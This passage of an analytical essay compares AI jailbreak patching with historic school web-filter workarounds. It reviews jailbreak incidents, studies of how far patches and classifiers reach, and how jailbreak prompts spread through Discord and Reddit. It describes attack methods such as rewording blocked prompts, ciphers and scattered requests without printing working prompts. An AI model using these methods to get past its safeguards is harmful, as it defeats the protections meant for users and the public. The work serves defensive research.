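Anthropic's patch for Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented response, but even there the patch lag is uncertain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates. The company released the model on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

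Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Access returned on July 1, 22 days after the release. Anthropic does not say when the classifier was ready, and much of the delay may have come from its talks with the government. The 22 days are therefore only an upper limit on how long the patch took.

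The public could use the technique for about three days at most, because the service was then switched off. That stopped the technique from being used before any patch was ready, but it also cut off everyone using the model legitimately.

People disagreed about whether the technique justified the government's action. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank published while the model was still offline, says the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic argued that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's account, a few days' delay did little harm, but there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

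Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4 and takes into account how far a jailbreak extends an attacker's abilities and how easily an attacker can obtain it. Assessors can also raise the rating if there is no near-term fix, which Anthropic expects could happen when a jailbreak exploits one of the model's fundamental capabilities. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. Ratings like these should help companies decide which reports to deal with first.

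For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. This commitment is useful, but it doesn't cover the time before someone reports the jailbreak or the time Anthropic takes to assess it.

A company can also believe it has fixed a jailbreak when it has not. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report based on an IEEE Spectrum article, relays a complaint from a researcher who had reported two working jailbreaks of Claude. Anthropic marked both as "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market flotation, he retried one and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He also says Anthropic did not answer his messages about it.

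This is one side's account, and it does not establish whether the patch never worked or a later change undid it. If the researcher is right, the failure is surprisingly basic. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) generally expected public jailbreaks to work less well when copied word for word, because companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, though the underlying mechanism often still works in a new form. The researcher calls his jailbreak Inception, which is also the name of one of two that the CERT Coordination Center published in April 2025. If it is the same technique, Anthropic had more than a year to patch it.

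These cases are too few and too unusual to give an average patch lag for AI companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each model's jailbreaks take to fix, how often people find them, and how severe they are. That would give outsiders a rough idea of both L and r. For now, they have only hints about r, such as CNAS's report that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it. The institute's testers are specialists, and a first success in six hours does not mean they could find another within six hours of each patch.

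### Patience and private workarounds

The model gives the chance that a workaround is open at a given moment. This is a reasonable measure for a student who wants to play a game during today's lunch break, but not for someone who can wait and needs to succeed only once. That person succeeds if a workaround is open at any point during the wait, which over W days has a probability of 1 − e^(−r(L+W)). With one new workaround every 3.5 days and a lag of one day, the chance is 25% at a given moment but 90% over a week. Cutting the lag to almost nothing lowers the weekly chance only to about 86%, provided the person is ready to use each workaround as soon as it appears.

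The harm from one success also varies widely. A student who reaches a game site wastes some time. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate on its own where a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. They expect it to work better where an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, since a patch may arrive before the attacker finishes. It also helps if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous, because the company may then notice it early.

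The model also leaves out workarounds that their users keep private, such as a Circumventor proxy on a home computer. Such a proxy could easily go unblocked until the student leaves school. Someone who finds a jailbreak can also keep it private, and may have a financial reason to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that, without legitimate and well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher might sell one on the black market.

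## How much a jailbreak patch covers beyond the attack that prompted it

A company that patches quickly can still fall behind if new workarounds keep arriving, so it also matters how many related workarounds each patch stops in advance (its patch reach). A blocklist entry against one of Peacefire's proxies had a patch reach of zero.

With jailbreaks, it is less obvious which attacks count as related. The closest variant is the same text with a different forbidden request inserted. A reworded text is a little further away, and the same trick done another way is further still. Nobody can list all the variants and count how many a patch stops, so researchers choose some and measure how much the patch lowers their success rate. The result depends heavily on which variants they choose.

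### What a filter could learn from one example

The National Academies committee considered a similar problem in 2002. Its members thought it would be very useful if someone who received an objectionable image could tell the filter, "I don't want to see any more stuff like this," but they thought this was quite unlikely to happen because one example doesn't show what "like this" means. A photograph of a naked couple on a beach could be an example of nudity, couples or beaches. The best systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to sort material even adequately.

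Vendors therefore made many corrections one at a time. A keyword filter missed new slang for a sexual act until the vendor added the word, and synonyms and deliberate misspellings could also get through. Vendors fixed overblocking in much the same way. In 1995 a major online service blocked every site containing the word "breast", then took breast cancer sites off the list after many complaints. In January 2002 Bennett Haselton of Peacefire told the committee about another blocked breast cancer site. It was apparently blocked because it shared a numeric address with other sites, so the earlier correction didn't help.

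### An update to ChatGPT in November 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a patch but could only guess how it worked. They had collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They tested 55 from the 11 main families of similar prompts and 129 drawn at random from smaller families. They combined these with forbidden questions on 13 subjects, from malware to legal advice, and put them to the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

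| Share of attempts that got an answer | March | June | November | November, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 prompts from the main families, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% | 38.8% |
| Most successful of the 55 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% | 85.7% |
| 129 other prompts, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% | – |
| Same questions, no jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% | – |

With the November version, the success rate of 39 of the 55 jailbreak prompts (70.9%) fell below 10%. But the model answered the same questions about as often as before when people asked them without a jailbreak. It also refused the blocked prompts when the only question in them was what 1 + 1 equals. OpenAI had apparently added something that recognised the jailbreak text whatever the request was, so the patch covered the closest variants of a jailbreak very well.

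The patch also worked on most of the prompts from smaller families. The results don't show whether OpenAI had collected those too or whether a safeguard built from the popular prompts also detected the rest. Three of the 129 prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Shen and colleagues then reworded the blocked prompts automatically, using translation, paraphrasing or random typos. The last column of the table gives the best result from any of these methods. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised the success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. They usually needed fewer than ten attempts to produce a version that worked better than the blocked original.

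On average, reworded prompts succeeded only 38.8% of the time, even with the best rewording method. That is well below the June figure and slightly below the rate for asking with no jailbreak at all, which is high because GPT-3.5 readily answered many of the questions, such as those about political lobbying. A little rewording made the best jailbreaks work again, though not the typical one, and attackers would naturally pick the best.

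These results concern one model from 2023, and OpenAI never described the safeguard. But they show that a patch can block a jailbreak regardless of the request inserted into it and still miss small changes to the jailbreak's own wording.

### One jailbreak turned into a thousand

The rapid response method that Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024 addresses the committee's doubt more directly, because it starts from a single example of each attack strategy. They tested it on six known strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. They also prepared a variant of each strategy and withheld it from the defence. If the strategy was to write the request in a cipher, for instance, the variant used a different code.

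The best defence tested cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) and that of variants by 93.6% (more than 15-fold). By this measure, the patch protected against much more than the attack that prompted it, though less completely.

The defence still needed a large number of examples, but a language model wrote nearly all of them. When the researchers trained the classifier only on many copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over the original strategies and the variants. With a thousand generated examples per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The committee was roughly right about how many examples a system needs, but in 2002 no program could have produced them from a single example.

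The language model also helps determine what counts as "like this". Before writing new examples, it had to summarise the strategy behind the jailbreak. Because it was trained on a great deal of text, it can make a reasonable guess at which features matter, while a filter trained only on the pictures people gave it had much less information to use. More capable models tended to write more useful examples. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, although the improvement across models was not steady.

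How much a patch covered also depended on its type. Another defence had a language model write text patterns for the system to match, which is fairly close to an old keyword filter. It also cut attacks that used the same strategy more than 15-fold after a single example, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants than the trained classifier did.

Even so, a 93.6% reduction gives less protection than it may appear to, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a variant worked half the time before the patch, and now works one time in 30. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

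1 − (29/30)^20 ≈ 49%

Real attempts would not be fully independent, and 20 suspicious prompts in a row might draw attention to the account. But if someone needs only one answer, the patch will mostly slow them down rather than stop them.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers fixed the variants in advance, so nobody designed an attack after studying the patched classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how the response works may find ways to exploit its weaknesses.

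### How patch reach fades

A patch can also cover less as attackers' habits change. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month's data to detect jailbreaks from the prompt alone, and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The jailbreaks in circulation had changed, even though nobody had been trying to beat this detector.

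The researchers then retrained the detector every week. Each version labelled the new week's prompts as harmless or as jailbreaks, and the researchers trained the next version on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. With this method, the detector missed about 0.3% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. Having people label every prompt would have done no better. The method works as long as each version detects nearly all of the following week's jailbreaks, so that few of the labels used to train the next version are wrong.

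It needed a good start, however. With only one week of human labels instead of a month, and retraining once a month, the detector did about as badly as one that was never updated. Throwing away old data hurt too. When they kept only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by the detector they had left alone. (Both figures allow it to flag 1% of harmless prompts.)

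The data probably make the problem look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 distinct texts on the website JailbreakChat. Piet and colleagues simulated daily use by drawing ten texts a day, favouring those with many votes or rising vote counts, and pairing each with a different harmful request. The detector was therefore tested repeatedly on many of the same texts. Most of the other jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, from which Piet and colleagues had removed many prompts that were not universal jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get round it.

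The retrained detector caught only 10% of the successful attacks from one unfamiliar type of computer-generated jailbreak and 14% from another, down from 99.7%. This suggests that weekly retraining extends a patch to gradual changes in familiar jailbreaks but hardly at all to new kinds.

For new kinds of jailbreak, they proposed a slower check called active monitoring. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five different types of harm, the system classifies the text as a jailbreak. Because this check depends on a jailbreak's effects rather than its wording, it caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks of the two unfamiliar types. It also flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, which is a high rate for automatic blocking. The researchers suggest using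 it to bring possible new jailbreaks to human analysts, who could add them to the detector's training data and so supply what Peng and colleagues would call the first example.

### Successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers

Shen and colleagues' blocked prompts failed because something detected the jailbreak, whereas Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are mainly trained to detect the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues explain that the team can respond to a new threat by changing the written rules and generating new training examples from them. In principle, this type of patch covers jailbreaks nobody has seen, provided the classifier can still identify the subject of the conversation.

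Attackers therefore tried to hide the subject. In further tests of the classifier's first version, Cunningham and colleagues found two families of attack that got through. One scattered the pieces of a request through harmless material, and the other had the model disguise its answer. The team responded by having the classifier judge the answer together with the prompt, rather than only adding examples of both attacks to the training data. School filter vendors had made a similar change when they began checking traffic patterns instead of addresses.

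Cunningham and colleagues then had people attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They called a jailbreak high-risk if, for more than five of the eight questions, it got answers detailed enough to count as harmful.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
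| Judges prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Adds a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Adds a check of the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The counts are very small, so the last version may look the most secure only by chance. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three later versions together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first generation's rate, so the improvement was probably real. The figures are weak evidence about which of the three is best. The versions are also hard to compare because they guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and the rewards partway through.

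Four jailbreaks got the first version to answer all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one jailbreak did so against the second version, and it took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the reward programme managed it against the last two versions, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the last version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find.

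Each redesign seems to have dealt with more than the attacks that led to it. It is harder to tell whether the patch that Anthropic made for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 did the same, because the company's figure of over 99% measures only how well the patch works against the technique that Amazon's researchers reported.

According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the model performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because classifiers detected the subject and routed the requests to that model. Anyone who got past the classifiers would have had a much more capable model. Anthropic's later system card for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak. That is mildly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how hard people had looked for one.

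### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to forbidden biology questions from the first system and over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, from the second.

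The institute spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, but it had to invent a new one for the second system. Some of the 40-fold improvement may therefore come from blocking known jailbreaks, a fairly basic kind of patching. The institute also credits additional layers of safeguards and more effort by companies to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

In the earlier model of patch lag, a longer search lowers r, the rate at which new workarounds appear. Suppose an expert spends two hours a day looking for jailbreaks, and the company patches each one a day after its first use. If each takes 10 minutes to find, the expert finds 12 a day, and at least one is almost always open. If each takes 7 hours, the expert finds one every 3.5 days, and the chance that at least one is open at a given moment falls to 25%. About 40 experts working separately would raise that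 chance to nearly 100% again. This assumes that the second jailbreak takes as long to find as the first, which need not be true.

The institute's experts also had help that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI said it gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also turned off some safeguards so that they could test the others separately. An outsider with the same skills would probably need longer. But far more people try to break a popular chatbot than work on a small government team.

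The 40-fold figure also comes from one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, compared 5 hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Classifiers trained on one subject may do nothing for another. The team later spent six hours getting hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This may mean that companies had begun to defend other subjects better, although the two figures may come from quite different tests.

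Companies also differ greatly in how hard their models are to jailbreak. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues attacked leading models with a representative set of jailbreaks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Across all the models they tested, the cost varied more than a hundredfold. The methods for making broad patches are public, so some of this gap probably reflects how much each company chose to spend on such patches.

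### Whether patches add up to robustness

Old jailbreak patches probably stay useful in a way that old blocklist entries did not. Most entries on the blocklist at Turner's school had fallen out of use, but an old jailbreak in a classifier's training data can still help the classifier recognise later ones after people stop using it. Piet and colleagues' results support this, since their detector got worse when they discarded part of its data.

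To check that old patches still worked, OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then attacked it with its newest automated tools, according to the model's system card, released in September 2026. OpenAI had improved its classifiers' coverage of universal jailbreaks found by such tools for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it put more effort into training the model itself for Astra.

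OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, which would mean the improvement didn't come from making the model refuse more of everything.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the test set, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from patches that block more than the attacks that prompted them. If the set consists mostly of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, a high score shows that OpenAI has fixed those, but is weaker evidence about the ones people will invent next. Shen and colleagues would have found the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 very secure if they had stopped before rewording their prompts.

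The main reason for doubt is that attackers respond to patches. Many published defences have fallen to attackers who adapted to them, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. The institute had already found a universal jailbreak for every system covered by its 2025 report. Automation also makes long search times less reassuring, since an attacker can buy more computing power more easily than more expert hours.

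Patches can also become less effective when the company improves the model they protect. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a more capable model may understand a language or code that a weaker classifier cannot, which lets an attacker converse with the model undetected. When the institute compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack, it found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A company therefore has to keep improving its safeguards to maintain the same protection.

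Successive patches seem to build up protection against people who copy jailbreaks from one another or make small changes to them. Peng and colleagues' variants, the weekly retraining and the end of some 10-minute breaks all support this. The evidence is much weaker for skilled attackers who study the current defence, because most published tests used attacks that researchers had chosen in advance. For those attackers, patching has so far made jailbreaks harder but not impossible.

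A better test would be to have the same experts attack the same model again after each patch. If the first universal jailbreak took 7 hours, the second 20 and the third 60, the patches would be making the model progressively harder to jailbreak. If each took about 7 hours, each patch would be blocking little beyond the attack that prompted it, much as the filter vendors blocked Peacefire's addresses one at a time.

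## How workarounds and jailbreaks pass from person to person

Patches seem to work much better against people who copy a jailbreak than against people who can write a new one, so it matters how many there are of each. At both schools and AI companies, a few people invent the workarounds that get past the restrictions. Some others turn a fiddly method into a program, a website or a block of text that anyone can paste. A much larger number copy the result, often without knowing how it works.

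The roles overlap. Bennett Haselton, who packaged the private proxy as Circumventor, also looked for inventors. Trotter noted in 2003 that he was using the Peacefire website to ask visitors for better ways round filters.

### Circles of friends

The National Academies committee thought in 2002 that blocking a page could make teenagers want it more, and that the more technically skilled ones often found a way in. It said the results were then "often widely circulated", at least among people close to those with the skills, but gave no figures. "Widely" may therefore have meant a group of friends rather than a whole school.

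When the National Academies committee visited schools and libraries, it found that students with internet access at home generally knew the most about getting around adults. Many students said they could change the parental controls on their own AOL accounts. But students with home access also had the least need for a workaround at school. Most students the committee met had unfiltered access elsewhere, usually at home, and looked up blocked pages there. Some of the demand for workarounds probably came from their friends without home access, and some from students who did not want to wait until the end of the day.

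Circumventor was easy to share because only one person in a group had to install it, and the others needed only an address. Nancy Willard, the online safety specialist, told Trotter that she expected technically sophisticated students to set up such systems for themselves and their friends. David Burt of N2H2 had conceded that his filter would probably miss a group of ten.

Students still share workarounds in closed groups. According to PSBA's *Keeping students safe from proxy bypass tools*, a notice from the network that connects public bodies in Wales, proxy tools often spread through invitation-only groups, frequently using Google Docs, and new versions appear as quickly as schools block the old ones. The notice promotes a filtering product and gives no data, but the method makes sense because schools usually need to keep Google Docs open, and a document's owner can replace a blocked address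 without contacting every reader.

### A mailing list with 2.2 million subscribers

Peacefire took the opposite approach and told as many people as it could. In August 2012 it claimed 2.2 million subscribers and described itself as the world's largest distribution network for proxy sites. The count was its own, and a list that has run for years collects a lot of abandoned email addresses. Peacefire also served people who were not students, since its home page gave advice for getting round filters at work and linked to a page for Chinese users. Still, if only 1% of subscribers used a given proxy, that would be 22,000 people.

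A list of that size could not keep filter companies out, so Peacefire relied on the delay before schools received updated blocklists. For people who found its best-known proxy already blocked, Peacefire's home page suggested setting up a "semi-private" address on a home computer.

Filter companies also tried to stop the instructions from spreading. The National Academies committee noted that blocklists often included sites that explained how to get round filters. Blocking those sites could do little against a mailing list, because a student could read the email at home and take the new address to school.

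Filter companies themselves sometimes helped students find unblocked sites. According to Peacefire, the makers of the WebSENSE filter spent five months publishing, as advertising, a daily list of pornographic sites that their competitors had failed to block. A student whose school used a competitor's filter could open the list by clicking a link to confirm that they were over 18.

Jailbreak researchers face a more serious version of this problem. Shen and colleagues published the jailbreak prompts they had collected to help companies build better defences, but anyone looking for a jailbreak could use the collection too.

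### Audience and lifetime

A workaround that many people know about usually doesn't last long, because one of them is likely to reveal it to the defender. A private one may last for years but helps only a few people.

Suppose n people use a workaround, and each of them gives it away at an average rate of q per day. They might brag about it, get caught using it, or work for a filter company. The defender then learns about it after 1/(nq) days on average. It takes another D days to prepare the block and distribute it. If everyone uses the workaround until then, the total use, counted in days of access per person and added up, is

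n × (1/(nq) + D) = 1/q + nD

The table uses an invented rate of one in 1,000 per person per day.

| People using it | Average time until the defender learns of it | Total days of use if blocking takes 3.5 more days | Total days of use if blocking takes 1 more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 days | 1,035 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 days | 1,350 | 1,004 |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 4,500 | 1,042 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 hours | 36,000 | 1,417 |

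The first term of the formula, 1/q, does not depend on the number of people. Ten people using a workaround for 100 days get as much use from it as 1,000 people using it for one day. Sharing it more widely increases total use only through nD, the use people get after the defender learns of it.

This fits Peacefire quite well, since nearly all use of its proxies came after the filter companies knew about them. If schools had received new blocklists within the hour, the mailing list would have been close to useless.

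An individual student would usually prefer a small group. In the table, access lasts about 103 days for someone in a group of ten, but less than four days for someone in a group of 10,000. Haselton opposed filtering in general, so he cared about total access, and it made sense for him to tell everyone.

The calculation probably makes wide sharing look better than it is. It assumes each new person is as discreet as the last, but a group of 10,000 consists mostly of strangers. It also leaves out the defender's ability to notice unusual traffic without being told.

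An AI company can apply a new block to every user at once, so its D can be much smaller than a school filter vendor's. Faster patching should therefore make publicly shared jailbreaks less useful and give people more reason to share them only in small groups. It would not necessarily reduce jailbreaking by people who already do it.

### Handing out proxies when some users are informants

People who help others get round national censorship have studied this problem in more detail. They need to give proxies to strangers, some of whom work for the censor.

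*Enemy At the Gateways* (2017) treats proxy distribution as a game between a distributor, who gives secret proxies to people who ask, and a censor, whose agents ask for proxies while pretending to be ordinary users. The agents report the proxies they receive to a central authority, which combines the reports and decides which proxies to block and when.

Suppose a distributor has 100 proxies and 1,000 users, 20 of whom are informants. If everyone gets the same proxy, a single informant can end access for all of them. If the distributor divides the users into groups of ten and gives each group its own proxy, the informants can expose at most 20 proxies, so at least 800 people keep their access. People whose proxies last are more likely to be genuine users, so the distributor can trust them with new ones.

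The censor can exploit that trust by waiting. In the game, it may delay blocking a proxy it has discovered, depending on the proxy's importance and the informant's reputation. An informant whose proxy stays open looks like a genuine user and may receive more proxies later. A school or an AI company could also leave a known workaround open to find out who uses it and what else they try. That seems reasonable when people use a jailbreak to make a model swear, but not when a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

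The model leaves out the possibility of getting a proxy from a friend, which matters a lot in schools. If ten students each tell ten others, more than 100 people have the proxy, and the person who set it up may not realize it. Keeping a workaround private depends on the discretion of everyone who has it, not just the person who first shared it.

Later researchers have tried similar ideas on Tor, a network that hides which sites people visit. Tor offers unlisted entry points, called bridges, to people whose governments block the listed ones. Lantern's *Bridges / private relays*, a collection of research summaries from the makers of another circumvention tool, describes a system called Lox that initially gives each bridge to only ten users, which happens to be the number of friends in Burt's example. According to the summaries, China takes anywhere from 2 to 36 days to discover a Tor bridge.

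Small groups give less protection if people belong to several of them. A censor who knows one proxy can find others by watching who connects to it and what other machines those people connect to. In simulations that Lantern summarises, a censor good at recognising proxy traffic used this technique to find nearly all of a fixed stock of proxies. It worked much less well when volunteers kept supplying new, short-lived proxies. In related simulations, the supply of new proxies relative to demand mattered more than how sophisticated the censor was. The earlier model of patch lag supports the same conclusion.

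Keeping a workaround private also makes it harder to know whether it still works. Lantern describes bridges in Belarus in 2020 and 2021 that received no connections even on days when nobody was blocking them, so counting connections couldn't show when the censor had blocked a bridge. A larger group of users would have noticed a block sooner.

### Who shared jailbreaks in 2023

Shen and colleagues provide the most detailed record of how people share jailbreaks. They gathered their 1,405 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, servers on the chat platform Discord, and websites where people share prompts. They counted 803 accounts that had shared at least one jailbreak.

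Of these 803 accounts, 632 (78.7%) shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 kept posting and refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, sharing nine each on average. The most active account shared 36 across three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

These numbers partly support the idea that a few people do most of the inventing. The 28 persistent accounts were 3.5% of the total and contributed up to 18% of the prompts. But accounts that posted only once contributed up to 45%, so the collection did not depend on a few frequent contributors. It is also hard to tell who invented a jailbreak, because the account that posted it may have copied it or changed a few words of an existing one.

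Far more people read jailbreak forums than post jailbreaks to them. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but the researchers found jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there, or roughly one member in 74. Some of the others presumably copied what they found, though there is no way to tell from the data how many.

Readers also helped test the jailbreaks. Comments under a post often discussed whether the prompt worked, which mattered because so many prompts came from amateurs. A public group can do this testing much better than a private one.

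Until August 2023, Discord and Reddit supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than 75%. Before then, jailbreaks had usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Shen and colleagues explain that users had begun to combine a jailbreak with a model and offer the two as a service, so visitors no longer had to paste in the jailbreak themselves, and that users turned to the forums more for promotion.

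Some of this shift may come from the choice of sources. Three of the six Discord servers in the study had no prompts after September, so their users may have moved to servers the researchers weren't following. The researchers had chosen servers from a public directory by taking the 20 largest that matched the word "ChatGPT" and keeping those with channels for collecting prompts. They mostly relied on users to label their own posts as jailbreaks. This is a sensible way to find popular jailbreaks, but it tends to miss small groups and people who avoid the word "jailbreak".

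### Did the popular jailbreaks die sooner?

Shen and colleagues found that the most popular jailbreaks lasted longer, the opposite of what we would expect if publicity shortened a jailbreak's life. They sorted the prompts into 131 families of similar texts. On average, families with fewer than nine prompts were shared by two accounts and lasted 42 days, while larger families were shared by 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

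This finding calls for caution. The researchers measured the time between the first and last posts in a family, so a family with more posts will tend to cover a longer period even if nothing else differs. They also suggest that people kept sharing the jailbreaks that worked and dropped the rest, so effectiveness may have caused both popularity and long life. A family can also survive after its original text stops working if people keep posting new versions.

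Publicizing a workaround hurts the people who use it only if the defender responds by blocking it. OpenAI did not release a patch against most of these jailbreaks until November, near the end of the study, so for most of the year people could share a jailbreak with thousands of strangers and lose very little. However, the oldest family, which told the model to play a character with no rules, stopped spreading after October, and Shen and colleagues think patching may have been the reason.

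Some users anticipated this trade-off. One family of prompts, which the researchers called "Anarchy", took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay looks deliberate, because people on Discord had explicitly asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time after the November update, and two of them came from Discord. This is consistent with obscurity having protected them, but three prompts are far too few to show that it did.

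### PrompTrend and the 2025 forums

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected a newer but much smaller sample. Its software searched Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub, Discord, X and security forums from January to May 2025. Removing duplicates and unreadable files left 198 items.

| Where the software found it | Items | Share | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
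| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% |

The paper describes the Discord items as "first-seen" there and suggests that jailbreaks develop on Discord before they move to slower platforms. This is plausible, and the 2023 data show a similar movement. But Gasmi and colleagues took a snapshot and did not follow items between platforms, so their figures show where the software found each item but don't establish where it began.

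They rewrote each item in 71 ways and tested the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some rewrites added an emotional appeal, for example, and others put the text into code. Only about 2% of attempts produced harmful content. This average includes many ineffective combinations, so it is a poor measure of how well the best jailbreak worked.

Methods that worked on one company's models often failed on another's. Only 12 of the 71 rewriting methods (16.9%) succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models. The best jailbreaks of 2023 transferred much better. Shen and colleagues found that prompts written for ChatGPT could reach success rates of 91% or more on four models from other developers.

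The two results are hard to compare because one is about the best prompts and the other is about methods of rewriting. If jailbreaks have become more specific, each one is useful to fewer people, and a person who copies one has to find a version for the right model. But some jailbreaks still worked on several models, such as the two that the CERT Coordination Center published in April 2025.

Gasmi and colleagues also scored each item for risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and none scored above 47. They infer that the most serious jailbreaks remain in private research or criminal forums. The scores are weak evidence for this. A third of each score depended on how popular the item was, so a dangerous jailbreak that few people had noticed would have scored lower. Gasmi and colleagues also changed the boundaries between risk levels after seeing the first results. The low scores might equally mean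 that companies had already patched the worst public jailbreaks.

The sample covers only public forums in English, and the software chose items partly by looking for security-related words. Like the 2023 collection, it mostly represents people who were willing to be found. Both collections are also old for this field, though *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) still draws on the 131 families from 2023 to describe jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord. The collections are good evidence that people shared jailbreaks much as students shared proxies, but poor evidence of how many people do so now.

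### Copying a text and sharing a proxy

Somebody has to run a proxy, and if 10,000 strangers used one on a student's home computer, the connection would become very slow. The student therefore has a practical reason to limit how many people use it. A jailbreak is only text, so copying it takes almost no effort, and it works just as well when other people have copies. Shutting down a website does not remove the copies saved elsewhere.

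Text is also harder to keep within a group. The owner of a home proxy can switch it off or change its address if too many people start using it. The Discord users who wanted to keep their jailbreaks private could only ask others not to share them.

When a proxy is blocked, the people who relied on it are left with an address that no longer works. A blocked jailbreak is more useful, because everyone who copied it can try to reword the text. In 2023, rewording was often enough to make the best jailbreaks work again.

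But a public jailbreak is also more useful to the defender than a public proxy was. Blocking one of Peacefire's proxies did nothing to stop the next, whereas an AI company can use one public jailbreak to block many similar ones. Posting a jailbreak can therefore get related ones blocked, including some that other people had hoped to keep private. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than students had with proxies, and it gets stronger as patches block a wider range of related jailbreaks.

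### People who do not need a network

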